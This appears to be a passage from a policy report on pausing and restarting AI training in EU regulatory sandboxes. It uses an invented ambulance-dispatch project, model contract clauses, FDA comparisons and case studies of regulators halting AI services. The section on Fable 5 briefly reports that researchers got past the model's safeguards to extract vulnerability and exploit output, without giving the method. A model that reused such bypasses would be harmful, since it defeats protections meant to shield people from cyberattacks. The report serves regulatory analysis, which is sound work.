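If the model makes 17 errors in the first test and 16 in the second, the company may reasonably object that the records were wrong, the 500 calls were unusual, or the test software failed. The plan should give the company a quick way to object, because waiting costs €3,840 a day.

The most likely objections are to the records. In three of the 17 calls, the crew found a burst appendix, but the caller had mentioned only a stomach ache, and the company argues that no dispatcher could have known. Without those three, the model made 14 errors, too few to trigger the alarm. The argument is partly fair, but the dispatchers' 2% probably includes similar calls. If the parties remove calls that no dispatcher could have recognised from the model's errors, they have to remove them from the dispatchers' errors too, which will lower the tolerance.

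In the invented plan, the dispatcher from another region who already advises the observers settles such disputes. She receives the 17 disputed calls mixed with 83 others and assigns each an urgency class from the transcript alone, without knowing which ones the model got wrong. If she saw only the disputed calls, she would know which answer the company wanted.

The company should not have a right to keep testing until the model passes, because repeated testing can also mislead in the company's favour. A model with a 4% error rate has a 15.1% chance of passing one test by making fewer than 16 errors, and a 38.9% chance of passing at least one of three. The plan therefore allows another test only if both contacts agree that something was wrong with an earlier one, and the new result replaces the old one whether it is better or worse.

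If the contacts still disagree, the company's chief executive and the head of the authority's sandbox unit decide within two working days, as they do for disputes over access. The stage cannot start until they decide, which can cost the company up to €7,680. This discourages the company from raising minor objections, but it also puts pressure on a small firm to give in. The parties could reduce that pressure by letting the company start the stage at its own risk, provided it discards the result if the decision goes against it.

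A formal suspension is an administrative decision, so the company can challenge it under national law. The preamble to the adopted rules, which Europalov reproduces, describes appeal rights for decisions on who may enter a sandbox but does not mention disputes over a test result. A court case would probably outlast the ten weeks of training anyway.

Abaluck's forecasts would be even harder to contest. To protect developers' secrets, the evaluators would release only their probabilities and put their explanations in sealed records for the regulator. A company that had to pause because a forecast rose from 1% to 4% could not point to a wrongly classified call or ask for another 500 calls. For such a trigger to survive a legal challenge, the regulator would have to let the company, or an independent expert acting for it, read the explanation for that forecast.

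## Pausing an experiment and starting it again

Article 57(11) of the EU AI Act lets a competent authority suspend a project's testing or the company's participation in the sandbox, temporarily or permanently, if the company cannot effectively mitigate a significant risk. A suspension is a formal decision, and it has no practical effect until an engineer stops the work. Most pauses will not need a formal suspension, because the sandbox plan can let named people order a pause by telephone.

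### Grounds and procedure

The Commission's common rules add detail to the power in the Act. The December 2025 draft went further than the Act, and press reports describe an adopted version that differs from both.

| | AI Act, Article 57(11) | European Commission draft, Article 8 | Adopted rules, as newmoney reports them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that the company cannot effectively mitigate | Authority may suspend | Authority may suspend | Authority must suspend if the risk is serious and irreparable |
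| Breach of the sandbox plan | Not a ground | Authority may suspend | Not mentioned |
| Reasoned request from the participant | Not a ground | Authority may suspend | Not mentioned |
| Notice to the AI Office | Required | Without undue delay, with reasons | Without undue delay, with reasons |

The change from "may" to "must" probably matters little to the company. The Act already requires the company to mitigate every significant risk, so an authority that found a risk without a remedy and let testing continue would be tolerating a breach. The duty could matter more to an injured patient who later argues that officials should have acted.

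The participant's own request is an odd ground for suspension, because a company can stop training without anyone's permission. A formal suspension would help a company show that an interruption, for example after two engineers resigned, was not a breach of the plan. But the company has to give reasons, which the authority passes on to the AI Office, so a firm that is running out of money may prefer to agree a new timetable.

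The notice to the AI Office is useful because a company suspended in one member state could apply to a sandbox in another. The draft application form covers the applicant and the project but not past suspensions, so authorities should ask about them. When the AI Office suspends a project in its own sandbox, it does not have to notify any other body. The amended Act, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to run that sandbox in close cooperation with the other relevant authorities, and they are the most likely to question its decision.

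Article 8 of the draft does not provide for a hearing, a maximum length for temporary suspensions or a way to end them. Other laws fill some of these gaps. If the sandbox authority is also the market surveillance authority, the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation normally gives a business at least ten working days to comment before a decision. In urgent cases the authority can decide first, but must then hear the business and review the decision promptly. It is unclear whether a company with nothing on the market yet can rely on these rules.

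Whether a pause order applies during a court challenge depends on the country. In Germany, a challenge normally stops an administrative order from taking effect, unless a statute provides otherwise or the authority orders immediate enforcement. In France, the order normally remains in force unless a judge suspends it. A company contesting a pause order could therefore continue its training run in Germany but would normally have to stop it in France.

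### Whether a breach of the plan is enough

A company suspended only for breaking the plan can argue that the authority must still show a risk. The Commission's best reply is that Article 58(1) requires it to set procedures for sandbox participation, exit and termination, and the terms for participants. A rule that a company can lose its place for ignoring the plan fits that mandate. The adopted preamble, which Europalov reproduces, also describes development in a sandbox as taking place "pursuant to a sandbox plan", a phrase that was not in the draft's preamble.

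That reply is more convincing for suspending participation than for suspending testing. Suspending participation ends a voluntary arrangement whose terms the company broke, while suspending testing forbids an activity that may be lawful, and the Act allows an authority to do that only because of risk.

The draft also treats any breach as impossible to mitigate, although some can be mitigated. If the invented ambulance company sends its Monday results on Tuesday, it has breached the plan, but it can mitigate the breach by sending later results on time.

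An authority can avoid the dispute by explaining how the breach affects risk. If the company withheld the results of failed tests, for example, officials can no longer judge whether the model is safe to develop further. The terms of participation can also include a separate ground for a pause, such as three breaches the company has not corrected within a week of a warning. The authority would then be enforcing a term the company had accepted.

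The Brussels Times reports that the member states' recommendation on other kinds of sandbox also covers experiments that merely fail. The AI Act, however, does not allow an authority to suspend a project for that reason. If the ambulance model has learned nothing by stage 8, the authority can advise the company to stop, but only the company can decide to do so and save the remaining €53,760 in chip rental.

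### Whether a suspended company can keep training

Article 57(11) lets the authority suspend "the testing process", but Article 57(5) lists training and testing as separate activities, so a company could argue that a training run may continue during a suspension. The reference to "development" in Article 57(11) supports a broader reading, and it would make little sense to stop the tests that reveal a fault while the training that causes it continues. The parties can settle the point by defining the testing process in the plan to include training runs.

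Suspending a company's participation has the opposite drawback, because a company outside the sandbox can normally continue the same run. A company training on licensed text, for example, could resume the same evening, and the observers who found the fault would no longer receive the run's results.

The invented company must delete the emergency calls, which contain personal data, when its participation ends, so a permanent suspension would halt its training. The effect of a temporary suspension is less clear, because participation has not ended but the company may process the calls only within the sandbox. The plan should require the company to keep the transcripts and block all access to them until the authority decides.

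Companies that train on other data would have to promise not to continue a suspended run after leaving the sandbox. A court is more likely to uphold the promise if it covers only that run and its checkpoints, for a fixed time. A general promise not to train similar models would put a small firm out of business and deter others from applying. An authority should be reluctant to suspend a company's participation over a fault in a model, since it can usually achieve more by keeping the company in the sandbox and stopping the work.

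### Tests on real people

The authority needs less evidence to stop a real-world test. Under Article 76 of the AI Act, the market surveillance authority can act when anyone informs it of a serious incident, or when it has other grounds to think the company is not meeting the conditions in Articles 60 and 61, which cover matters such as informed consent. It can suspend or end the test, or require changes to any part of it, without having to show that mitigation is impossible.

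The authority's decision must state the grounds and explain how the company can challenge it. The decision applies only on the authority's own territory, so if a trial covers control rooms in two countries, the authority in each has to decide. The authority must explain why it acted to its counterparts in other states where the trial is taking place.

If a serious incident occurs, Article 60(7) requires the company itself to mitigate the problem immediately or suspend the test until it can. If it can do neither, it must end the test. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

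In the invented stroke case, where an update displayed the system's rankings at one dispatcher's desk, the company could switch off the display within minutes. But if the company did not know why the update had switched the display on, the same thing could happen at another desk, so it would have to suspend the trial until it found out. The authority could then require the company to run the system on a computer with no connection to the dispatchers' screens.

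Here a recall means the company removes the software from the control room, withdraws its access to live calls and confirms both in the logs. Recalling a system from one control room is easier than recalling it from 200 employees' telephones, so the company should write the recall procedure before it chooses the size of the trial.

### Stopping the machines

To pause a training run, the engineer normally saves a checkpoint first. A full checkpoint of a model with eight billion parameters takes up roughly 100 gigabytes, about two thirds of which is the internal state of the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The system can usually save it within minutes. If the run is causing harm, for example because call data are leaving the isolated environment, the engineer cuts the connection and stops the run without saving.

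The company should therefore save checkpoints automatically between the weekly ones. If it had only weekly checkpoints and stopped on a Thursday evening, three days into a stage, it would lose €11,520 of work. Saving every four hours would limit the loss to €640.

The engineer then cancels the job. Software that manages large groups of chips often restarts failed jobs automatically, which could undo a pause within minutes. So the engineer also has to remove the job from the queue, along with any later jobs due to start when it ends. The practice halts in weeks 7 and 11 of the invented project should include a check an hour later that nothing has restarted.

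Stopping the run leaves every existing copy of the model usable. An engineer may have put checkpoint 6 on a test server, and a colleague may be using it to sort old calls. The company lists all the copies, blocks access to them and records a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When work resumes, the observers can compare the hashes to confirm that the company has restarted from the agreed checkpoint.

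The company also has to prevent its systems from deleting the logs. Many systems delete records after a fixed period, such as 30 days, but an investigation may need entries from the first stage. The European Commission draft requires the authority to keep secure records of sandbox activities, so the case officer should store a copy of the pause order and the list of checkpoints outside the company's systems.

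Finally, the company decides whether to keep the chips. Under an hourly contract, releasing them stops the charges, but another customer may take them and the company may wait weeks for replacements. Providers normally erase the machines' local disks on release, so the engineer has to copy the logs and checkpoints first. Releasing the chips also gives observers outside evidence of the pause, because the provider's bill shows no further use. If the company keeps the machines, observers need other evidence, such as the chips' activity records.

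### Full and partial pauses

The person who orders a pause should specify what must stop. An order to "suspend everything" could prevent the company from running the tests that would identify the fault.

| Kind of pause | What stops | What continues | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Training and all use of the model | Preserving and reading records | A checkpoint reproduces a caller's address, and nobody yet knows how many copies exist |
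| Hold on the next stage | Further training | Tests on saved checkpoints and repairs to the data | Both Monday tests find too many errors |
| Hold on one source of data | Training on the disputed records | Training on the other records | One ambulance service may not have had the right to share its calls |
| Hold on use | Access to checkpoints by staff outside the team | Training and testing | An employee has used a checkpoint on a different project |
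| Hold on the live trial | Processing of live calls | Work on recordings | A ranking appears on a dispatcher's screen |

Partial pauses are less disruptive than full ones but harder to check. Observers can see from the chips' activity that a run has stopped, but not that a continuing run has stopped using one ambulance service's calls. To check that, they need the list of records that the training software reads. If they cannot get it, a full pause for a day may be fairer than a partial one that nobody can verify.

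The choice also affects the evidence. If the company drops one ambulance service's calls during stage 6, checkpoint 6 will have been trained on a different mixture of calls than earlier checkpoints were. Its score may then change because of the new mixture, so the technical expert will not be able to tell whether the original fault has gone.

### What a two-week pause costs

If the invented company keeps its 64 chips during a 14-day pause, it pays €3,840 a day, or €53,760 in total. At the same price of €2.50 per chip per hour, keeping 100,000 chips for 14 days would cost €84 million. Actual prices vary with the type of chip, the length of the contract and demand. At €4 per chip per hour, the two pauses would cost €86,016 and €134.4 million.

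In both cases, two weeks of idle chips cost a fifth as much as ten weeks of training. But the larger run costs €6 million a day, so waiting three days for an official's written decision costs its developer €18 million. A sandbox for a run of that size would need reviewers on duty at night and at weekends, which few authorities could provide.

These figures overstate what a large developer would lose, because it has many other jobs waiting and can put one on the idle chips within hours. The authority should ask what that job is, in case it is a copy of the suspended run. A small company with one project has no other use for its chips, so releasing them may be its only way to save money.

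Besides adding rental costs, a pause can delay later stages of a project. In the invented project, a two-week pause during training would push the silent trial into the weeks set aside for deleting data, so the parties would have to shorten the four-week final test or extend the project. Staff must also be paid during a pause, though they can use the time to investigate the fault.

### Clinical holds on drug trials

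The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long halted drug trials and let them restart. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first submit an application. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already running. During a hold on a running trial, the company may not enrol new patients, and it normally takes existing patients off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

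The grounds are in a federal regulation, 21 CFR 312.42. For the earliest trials, they include:

- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to the people taking part
- unqualified investigators
- a misleading or materially incomplete brochure for investigators
- too little information to assess the risks

The FDA can also stop a later-phase trial whose design clearly cannot meet its stated objectives. Under Article 57(11), an EU authority has to identify a significant risk before it can suspend an AI project, whereas the FDA can refuse to let a trial proceed because the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. A sandbox plan can have a similar effect by requiring that observers receive the results of each stage before the next one starts.

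Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold. It may give the order by telephone, but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every question the FDA raised, the agency has 30 days to lift the hold or explain in writing why it will not. If the FDA misses the deadline, the trial still cannot resume until the agency gives permission. A company that disagrees can ask for reconsideration, first from the officials who reviewed the trial and then from more senior ones.

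The FDA routinely puts drug trials on hold. In *Investigational New Drug applications* (2016), Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser of the FDA examined about 1,400 applications from a single year and found that the agency had put roughly 9% on hold. These were new applications, so many of the holds came before any patient had taken the drug, when a delay does less harm. The FDA can also impose a partial hold, for example by forbidding a higher dose while patients continue on the lower one.

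The FDA's deadlines would be too slow for a training run. If the ambulance company waited 30 days for the written reasons and 30 more for an answer, its idle chips would cost €230,400, close to the €268,800 it pays for all ten weeks of training. An FDA hold also differs from a pause in training, because it stops people from receiving the drug but lets the company keep improving it in the laboratory. It is most like suspending a live trial in a sandbox, where it is easier to justify making the company wait for the regulator's written permission.

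### Evidence for a restart

Before the first pause, the parties should agree on the conditions for restarting, while neither side knows which conditions will suit it. After a failed test in the invented project, the company needs permission to repeat the faulty stage and, later, separate permission to go on to the next one.

Suppose checkpoint 4 fails both tests on Monday 6 March 2028. By Thursday evening the company has traced the errors to a batch of calls with the wrong urgency classes. It shows the observers the batch, removes it and repeats stage 4 from checkpoint 3. The repeated stage ends the following Wednesday, and the new checkpoint passes its test on Thursday 16 March. The project has lost ten days and €38,400 in chip costs.

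An explanation is enough for the first decision because the repeated stage can do little harm and the company pays for it. The second decision needs a stricter test than the weekly one, which misses a 4% rate of serious errors 15.1% of the time, too often for a model that has just failed.

The parties therefore allow no more than 12 errors in 500 new calls. The 4% model has a 3.6% chance of passing. A model exactly at the 2% tolerance has only a 79.3% chance, so the company may take the test twice, each time on new calls. The chance of passing at least once is then 95.7% for the 2% model and 7.1% for the 4% model. Compared with the weekly limit, this more than halves the 4% model's chance of passing and leaves the 2% model's chance about the same. The ambulance services must keep another 1,000 calls sealed for each restart.

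The observers also check that the run has resumed properly. The engineer repeats a few training steps from just before the checkpoint and compares the model's average error with the original log. Small differences are normal, because chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order. A sudden jump in the error suggests that the company did not restore the training algorithm's internal state or resumed at the wrong place in the data.

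### A model clause

The clause has to settle who pays for a pause. An authority that paid for every pause would order too few, but one that never paid would have less reason to hurry. In the invented plan, the company pays for reasonable precautions, including false alarms, and the authority pays only for extensions without a proper basis. The most it could owe is €42,240, for days 4 to 14. If national budget rules forbid such payments, the parties can add the lost days to the project instead. No authority could make the same promise for a project using 100,000 chips, because 11 days would cost €66 million.

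The parties also have to decide what happens if the authority does not reply. Under the clause, training can resume without a reply, because a faulty model in an isolated environment can be dealt with at the next test. The live trial can never resume without a reply.

The research lead, the case officer or the data protection authority's official may order a pause by telephoning the engineer on duty, who carries it out within an hour. The engineer halts the run without waiting for an order if a checkpoint reproduces a caller's details. The medical director of either ambulance service may stop the silent trial. The order names what must stop. If it does not, training and all use of checkpoints stop, but tests to find the cause continue. Whoever gives the order enters the reasons in the shared record within one working day. A pause ends after three days unless the head of the authority's sandbox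 unit extends it in writing, stating the risk and why a milder measure would not be enough. It ends after 14 days in total unless the authority has formally suspended the testing or the company's participation. The company pays for its chips during a pause, but if a review finds that an extension had no basis in this plan or in law, the authority pays €3,840 for each day after the third. The company may challenge an extension before the head of the authority's legal department, who has taken no part in the project and decides within two working days. The pause continues until then. The company may challenge a formal suspension in court. To restart, the company explains the cause in writing, describes the remedy and lists every copy of the affected checkpoints. The authority answers within two working days, and if it does not, the company may repeat the affected stage. The next stage starts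 when the new checkpoint makes no more than 12 serious errors in 500 new calls, in at most two attempts. The silent trial resumes only with the authority's written permission and the agreement of both medical directors. If the authority suspends the company's participation because of a fault in the model, the company does not continue that training run or use its checkpoints for three months, unless it first shows the authority that it has removed the fault.

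## Cases in which authorities have halted AI work

There is no public record of an authority suspending an AI project in a regulatory sandbox. This is only weak evidence that such projects run smoothly. Few AI sandboxes have operated for long, and most advise on legal questions, so officials have had few live projects to stop. An EU authority that suspends a project has to tell the AI Office but not the public, and a participant in difficulty can leave before anyone formally decides to suspend its project.

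Authorities have halted AI work outside sandboxes, using powers that a sandbox agreement would leave in place.

| Halt | Legal basis | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: ChatGPT, 2023 | GDPR limit on processing | The service in Italy | Four weeks | New privacy notices, a way to object, age checks |
| Brazil: Meta, 2024 | Preventive measure under data protection law | Use of personal data in Brazil to train generative AI | 59 days | A compliance plan |
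| Ireland: X, 2024 | Application to the High Court under data protection law | Use of some Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok | Four weeks provisionally, then permanently | The court case ended with a permanent undertaking |
| US: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Probably export control law | Everyone's access to both models | 18 days | A new safeguard and promises to the government |
| US: cryptography research, 2026 | None; a reported request | Unclear | Unclear | No announced end |

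### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a software fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in a few cases, payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, did not check users' ages, and seemed to have no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.

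OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and refunded Italian subscribers after an order from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The order did not prevent OpenAI from training on the data of people outside Italy. On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions with deadlines. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had expanded its privacy notice, let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

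The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries to estimate the effect of Italy's ChatGPT block. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, three years after the halt. The Garante used the same power to order a halt against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025.

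The conditions in the April list resemble those of a sandbox plan, but they came after the launch. OpenAI could have met most of them before releasing ChatGPT, and an earlier agreement could have set them without cutting off any users. But OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so no single authority led on its GDPR compliance, and an agreement with the Garante would not have stopped the French or Spanish authority from acting.

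### Brazil and Meta

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend the part of its new privacy policy that allowed it to train generative AI on personal data. According to the law firm Campos Thomaz's note *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024), Meta had to stop this processing immediately in all its products, and the order also protected people who did not use them. For example, someone without a Facebook account might appear in a friend's photograph.

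The authority threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. That was a trivial amount for Meta. The company asked the authority to reconsider, and on 10 July the ANPD upheld the order but gave Meta more time to prove that it had complied, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. Meta then withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil, so users lost features that the order had not mentioned.

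Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024), a statement from a Brazilian research organisation, welcomed the ANPD's decision against Meta as consistent with administrative and data protection law. The dispute was partly about whether a company can rely on its own legitimate interests to train AI on people's posts without asking them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes the choice of legal basis as something data protection authorities worldwide are still working out.

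The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after approving a compliance plan. According to Digital Policy Alert, Meta agreed to notify Facebook and Instagram users, explain the processing more clearly, tell people they could object, and exclude data from under-18s' accounts. These measures did not change any model Meta had already trained. The notices started going out on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Brazil* (2024).

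The halt lasted 59 days, during which Meta could still train on data from other countries. The hypothetical ambulance company has only its transcripts, so a halt of that length would leave it with nothing to train on.

Meta and the ANPD could have agreed on the notices and the exclusion of minors before the policy took effect. The ANPD (2024) was already preparing a suitable procedure, a pilot sandbox for AI and data protection, and its lawyers had found the plan legally feasible. It has continued to investigate AI products without waiting for companies to approach it. In a 2026 technical note on Grok, ANPD officials wrote that complaints about the chatbot matched the results of their own repeated tests.

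### Ireland and X

X, formerly Twitter, began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok on 7 May 2024. It didn't introduce a setting that let people refuse until July, and not all users got it at once. The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises X for the whole EU because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. In early August, the Commission asked the High Court to suspend the processing, using for the first time a section of Ireland's Data Protection Act that covers urgent risks to people's rights.

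On 8 August X undertook to stop training on the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. It made the undertaking permanent on 4 September, and the regulator ended the case before the court had to rule. An undertaking to a court is stronger than a promise in a sandbox plan, because a company that breaks it risks punishment for contempt.

The undertaking covered the posts but not the models already trained on them. X's sister company xAI released a test version of Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after X's first promise. The Commission then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, for a common position. The Board replied in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that an authority could even order a company to erase such a model. In April 2025 the Commission opened an inquiry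 into Grok's training on public posts.

An agreement in this case would have needed to require X to offer the setting to everyone before collecting any posts, and to record which posts went into which training run. Without that record, neither X nor the regulator can tell which models a later order should cover.

### The US order on Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from both models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check customers' nationality, so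 it had to cut off all of them to be sure of complying.

The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 its most likely basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence for particular exports, as the department had often done with chips for China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model and doubts that those controls cover using a model over the internet. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the law did not yet cover it.

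The government and Anthropic also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case also producing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. That is strong evidence that the demonstration gave attackers little new help, but it does not show whether the same method could have drawn more dangerous output from Fable 5.

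Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also attributes the decision to security commitments. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard.

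The new classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often, so users are still affected. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the episode will push other countries towards their own models because it showed that even allies can lose access overnight.

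The order did not stop any training, but it did cover Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that barring them from the model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. An agreement could have avoided this by exempting named staff working on the repair. It could also have required the government to describe the fault in writing; Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

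It would have been harder to agree in advance on how serious a bypass must be to justify a halt. Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Someone would still have to decide what total score is high enough, and a company has an interest in setting that threshold high.

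Authorities can halt work even when the developer cooperated with them before release. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and worked with it to reduce the risks, yet the order came three days after release.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

The fifth case concerns research itself. According to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which small, defined teams could continue in close coordination with the agency. A researcher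 who would have to stop under the first version might only have to change teams under the second.

The request followed private warnings from the companies. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

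In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said that they had promptly told the government, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a request or announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP concluded that the companies were still running encryption tests. They wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but that would also be true if only a small team were doing it.

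Stolen results could help an attacker, and limiting access reduces the chance of theft. But a company that stops testing does not know what its next model can do, and may release one that can break codes. The clearest change so far is that the companies have brought forward the move of their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

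A request has no appeal procedure, because there is no decision to appeal. The company must also guess what would allow the work to resume. An agreement could have defined which experiments count as cryptography research, separated safety tests from attempts to find new attacks, and set a date for reviewing the restriction. The parties would have had to keep parts of it secret, since a precise description of the forbidden experiments would show others where to look for new attacks.

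VandeHei also reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, but does not name the models. If the report is correct, halts on national security grounds are more common than is publicly known.

### What the halts have in common

None of the five halts rested on a law written for AI. Data protection authorities were responsible for three and national security officials for the other two. This fits the law, since most AI development falls under the GDPR but outside the AI Act. The data protection authority is the regulator most likely to stop a company's work during training, so that authority should help write the sandbox plan.

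Company promises ended the halt in Brazil and helped end the one on Fable 5. The Italian halt ended similarly, after OpenAI met a list of conditions. In Ireland, X's promise ended the court case but made the halt permanent. The other companies gave up far less than the authorities had first stopped. Meta could train on adults' posts again once it had notified them, and Anthropic restored the same model behind a better filter. A regulator might fairly count these outcomes as successes, because people gained notices, choices or safeguards they had lacked. But the terms emerged under pressure, while users were cut off or a court date was approaching, and people whose data had already gone into a model gained little.

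Only the Brazilian and Irish halts concerned training, and they restricted the data that the companies could use, not the training run itself. There is no public evidence that Meta or X interrupted a run to comply. The issues that the model pause clause covers, such as who stops the chips and which checkpoint to restart from, have therefore hardly come up in public.

The cases also show a gap in the invented plan, which covers pauses ordered by people who signed it. An order could come from an authority that never joined the sandbox. The ambulance company has a copy of the language model it started from, so it would not lose the model overnight as Fable 5's customers did, but a company that fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers could. The parties add a short term to Annex B:

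> If another authority restricts the project, or the company loses access to a model or service it depends on, the company phones the case officer the same day and keeps all checkpoints and logs unless the law forbids it. The parties treat the interruption as a reason to extend the project.

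## Ending the project, and what finished sandboxes have shown

The sandbox plan sets a project's last day, which for the invented ambulance tool is Friday 7 July 2028. By then the silent trial is over and the company has deleted the emergency calls. The authority must still give the company a report on the project, and the parties have to decide what happens to the observers' notes and close their accounts.

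### The written proof and the exit report

Under Article 57(7) of the AI Act (text on ai-act-law.eu), a participant can ask for written proof of the activities it successfully carried out in the sandbox. The authority must also write an exit report on the activities, their results and the lessons learned, whether or not the participant asks for one.

The European Commission's draft rules of December 2025 set minimum contents for the written proof and the exit report. The written proof covers the type of work (development, training, validation or testing), the sector, the legal requirements the authority evaluated, and whether the participant completed the project. The exit report includes all of this, plus the main regulatory issues and how the parties resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar projects.

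The draft requires the authority to deliver the exit report within two months of the end of participation, which for the invented project means by 7 September 2028. It sets no deadline for the written proof. The adopted rules may differ on both points, so the parties should agree dates in the plan.

Under the invented plan, the project is complete once the company has run the final test, so it can get its written proof even if the model misses the target.

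The draft's list does not mention failed tests, pauses or changes to the training data. The stroke patient's case would have to appear, as a serious incident. A faulty batch of calls that stopped training for ten days in March would not, although the next company to train on emergency calls would learn more from it. The AI Act's requirement to report "results" is wide enough to cover such faults, but an authority working through the draft's list could leave them out. The parties therefore agree in the plan that the exit report will list every checkpoint with its scores, and every pause with its cause. Part of the report might read:

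> In the final test on 6,000 sealed calls, the system put 561 of the 600 life-threatening calls (93.5%) in the top class, against an objective of 570. Dispatchers had put 546 of them there. The system put 1,470 calls in the top class in total, within the limit of 1,500. The company completed the project but missed its objective by nine calls.

A sample of 600 leaves a margin of about two percentage points either way, so the true rate probably lies between 91.5% and 95.5%, a range that includes the 95% target. The exit report should include this range, because a reader who sees only "missed its objective" would read too much into a shortfall of nine calls.

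The company deletes the transcripts in week 26, but the report may arrive two months later. If somebody then questions a figure, nobody can recalculate it. The invented authority therefore drafts the numerical part of the report in week 25 and checks it against the raw records.

### Who may read the documents, and what they prove

The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board may read an exit report only if the participant agrees. Under the Act, the full report can be published only if both the participant and the authority agree. The draft requires the authority to publish it once the participant agrees. Under either, the participant can keep the full report private, but the draft lets the authority publish key findings that are not confidential.

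Companies will be more willing to publish flattering reports than embarrassing ones, so the published reports will probably make sandboxes look more successful than they are. Language is a smaller obstacle to using the reports. According to the preamble in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), authorities should publish in an official EU language, if possible one that many foreign developers understand.

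Neither document has the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, in which a provider takes responsibility for its product meeting the Act's requirements. A company can show them as evidence to a certifier or a market surveillance authority. Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) suggests they will help companies write their technical documentation and may significantly speed up conformity assessment.

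The invented company may save less time than that, since its tool doesn't need an outside certifier unless it also counts as a medical device that requires one. The report would be more useful later, if an inspector asked how the company had tested its data.

The exit report also describes only the model that existed in July 2028. If the company retrains the system on new calls in 2029, the scores in the report are those of the earlier model. The report should therefore include the hash of the final checkpoint, so that an inspector can tell whether the product on sale is the one the authority observed.

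### Ending access and keeping records

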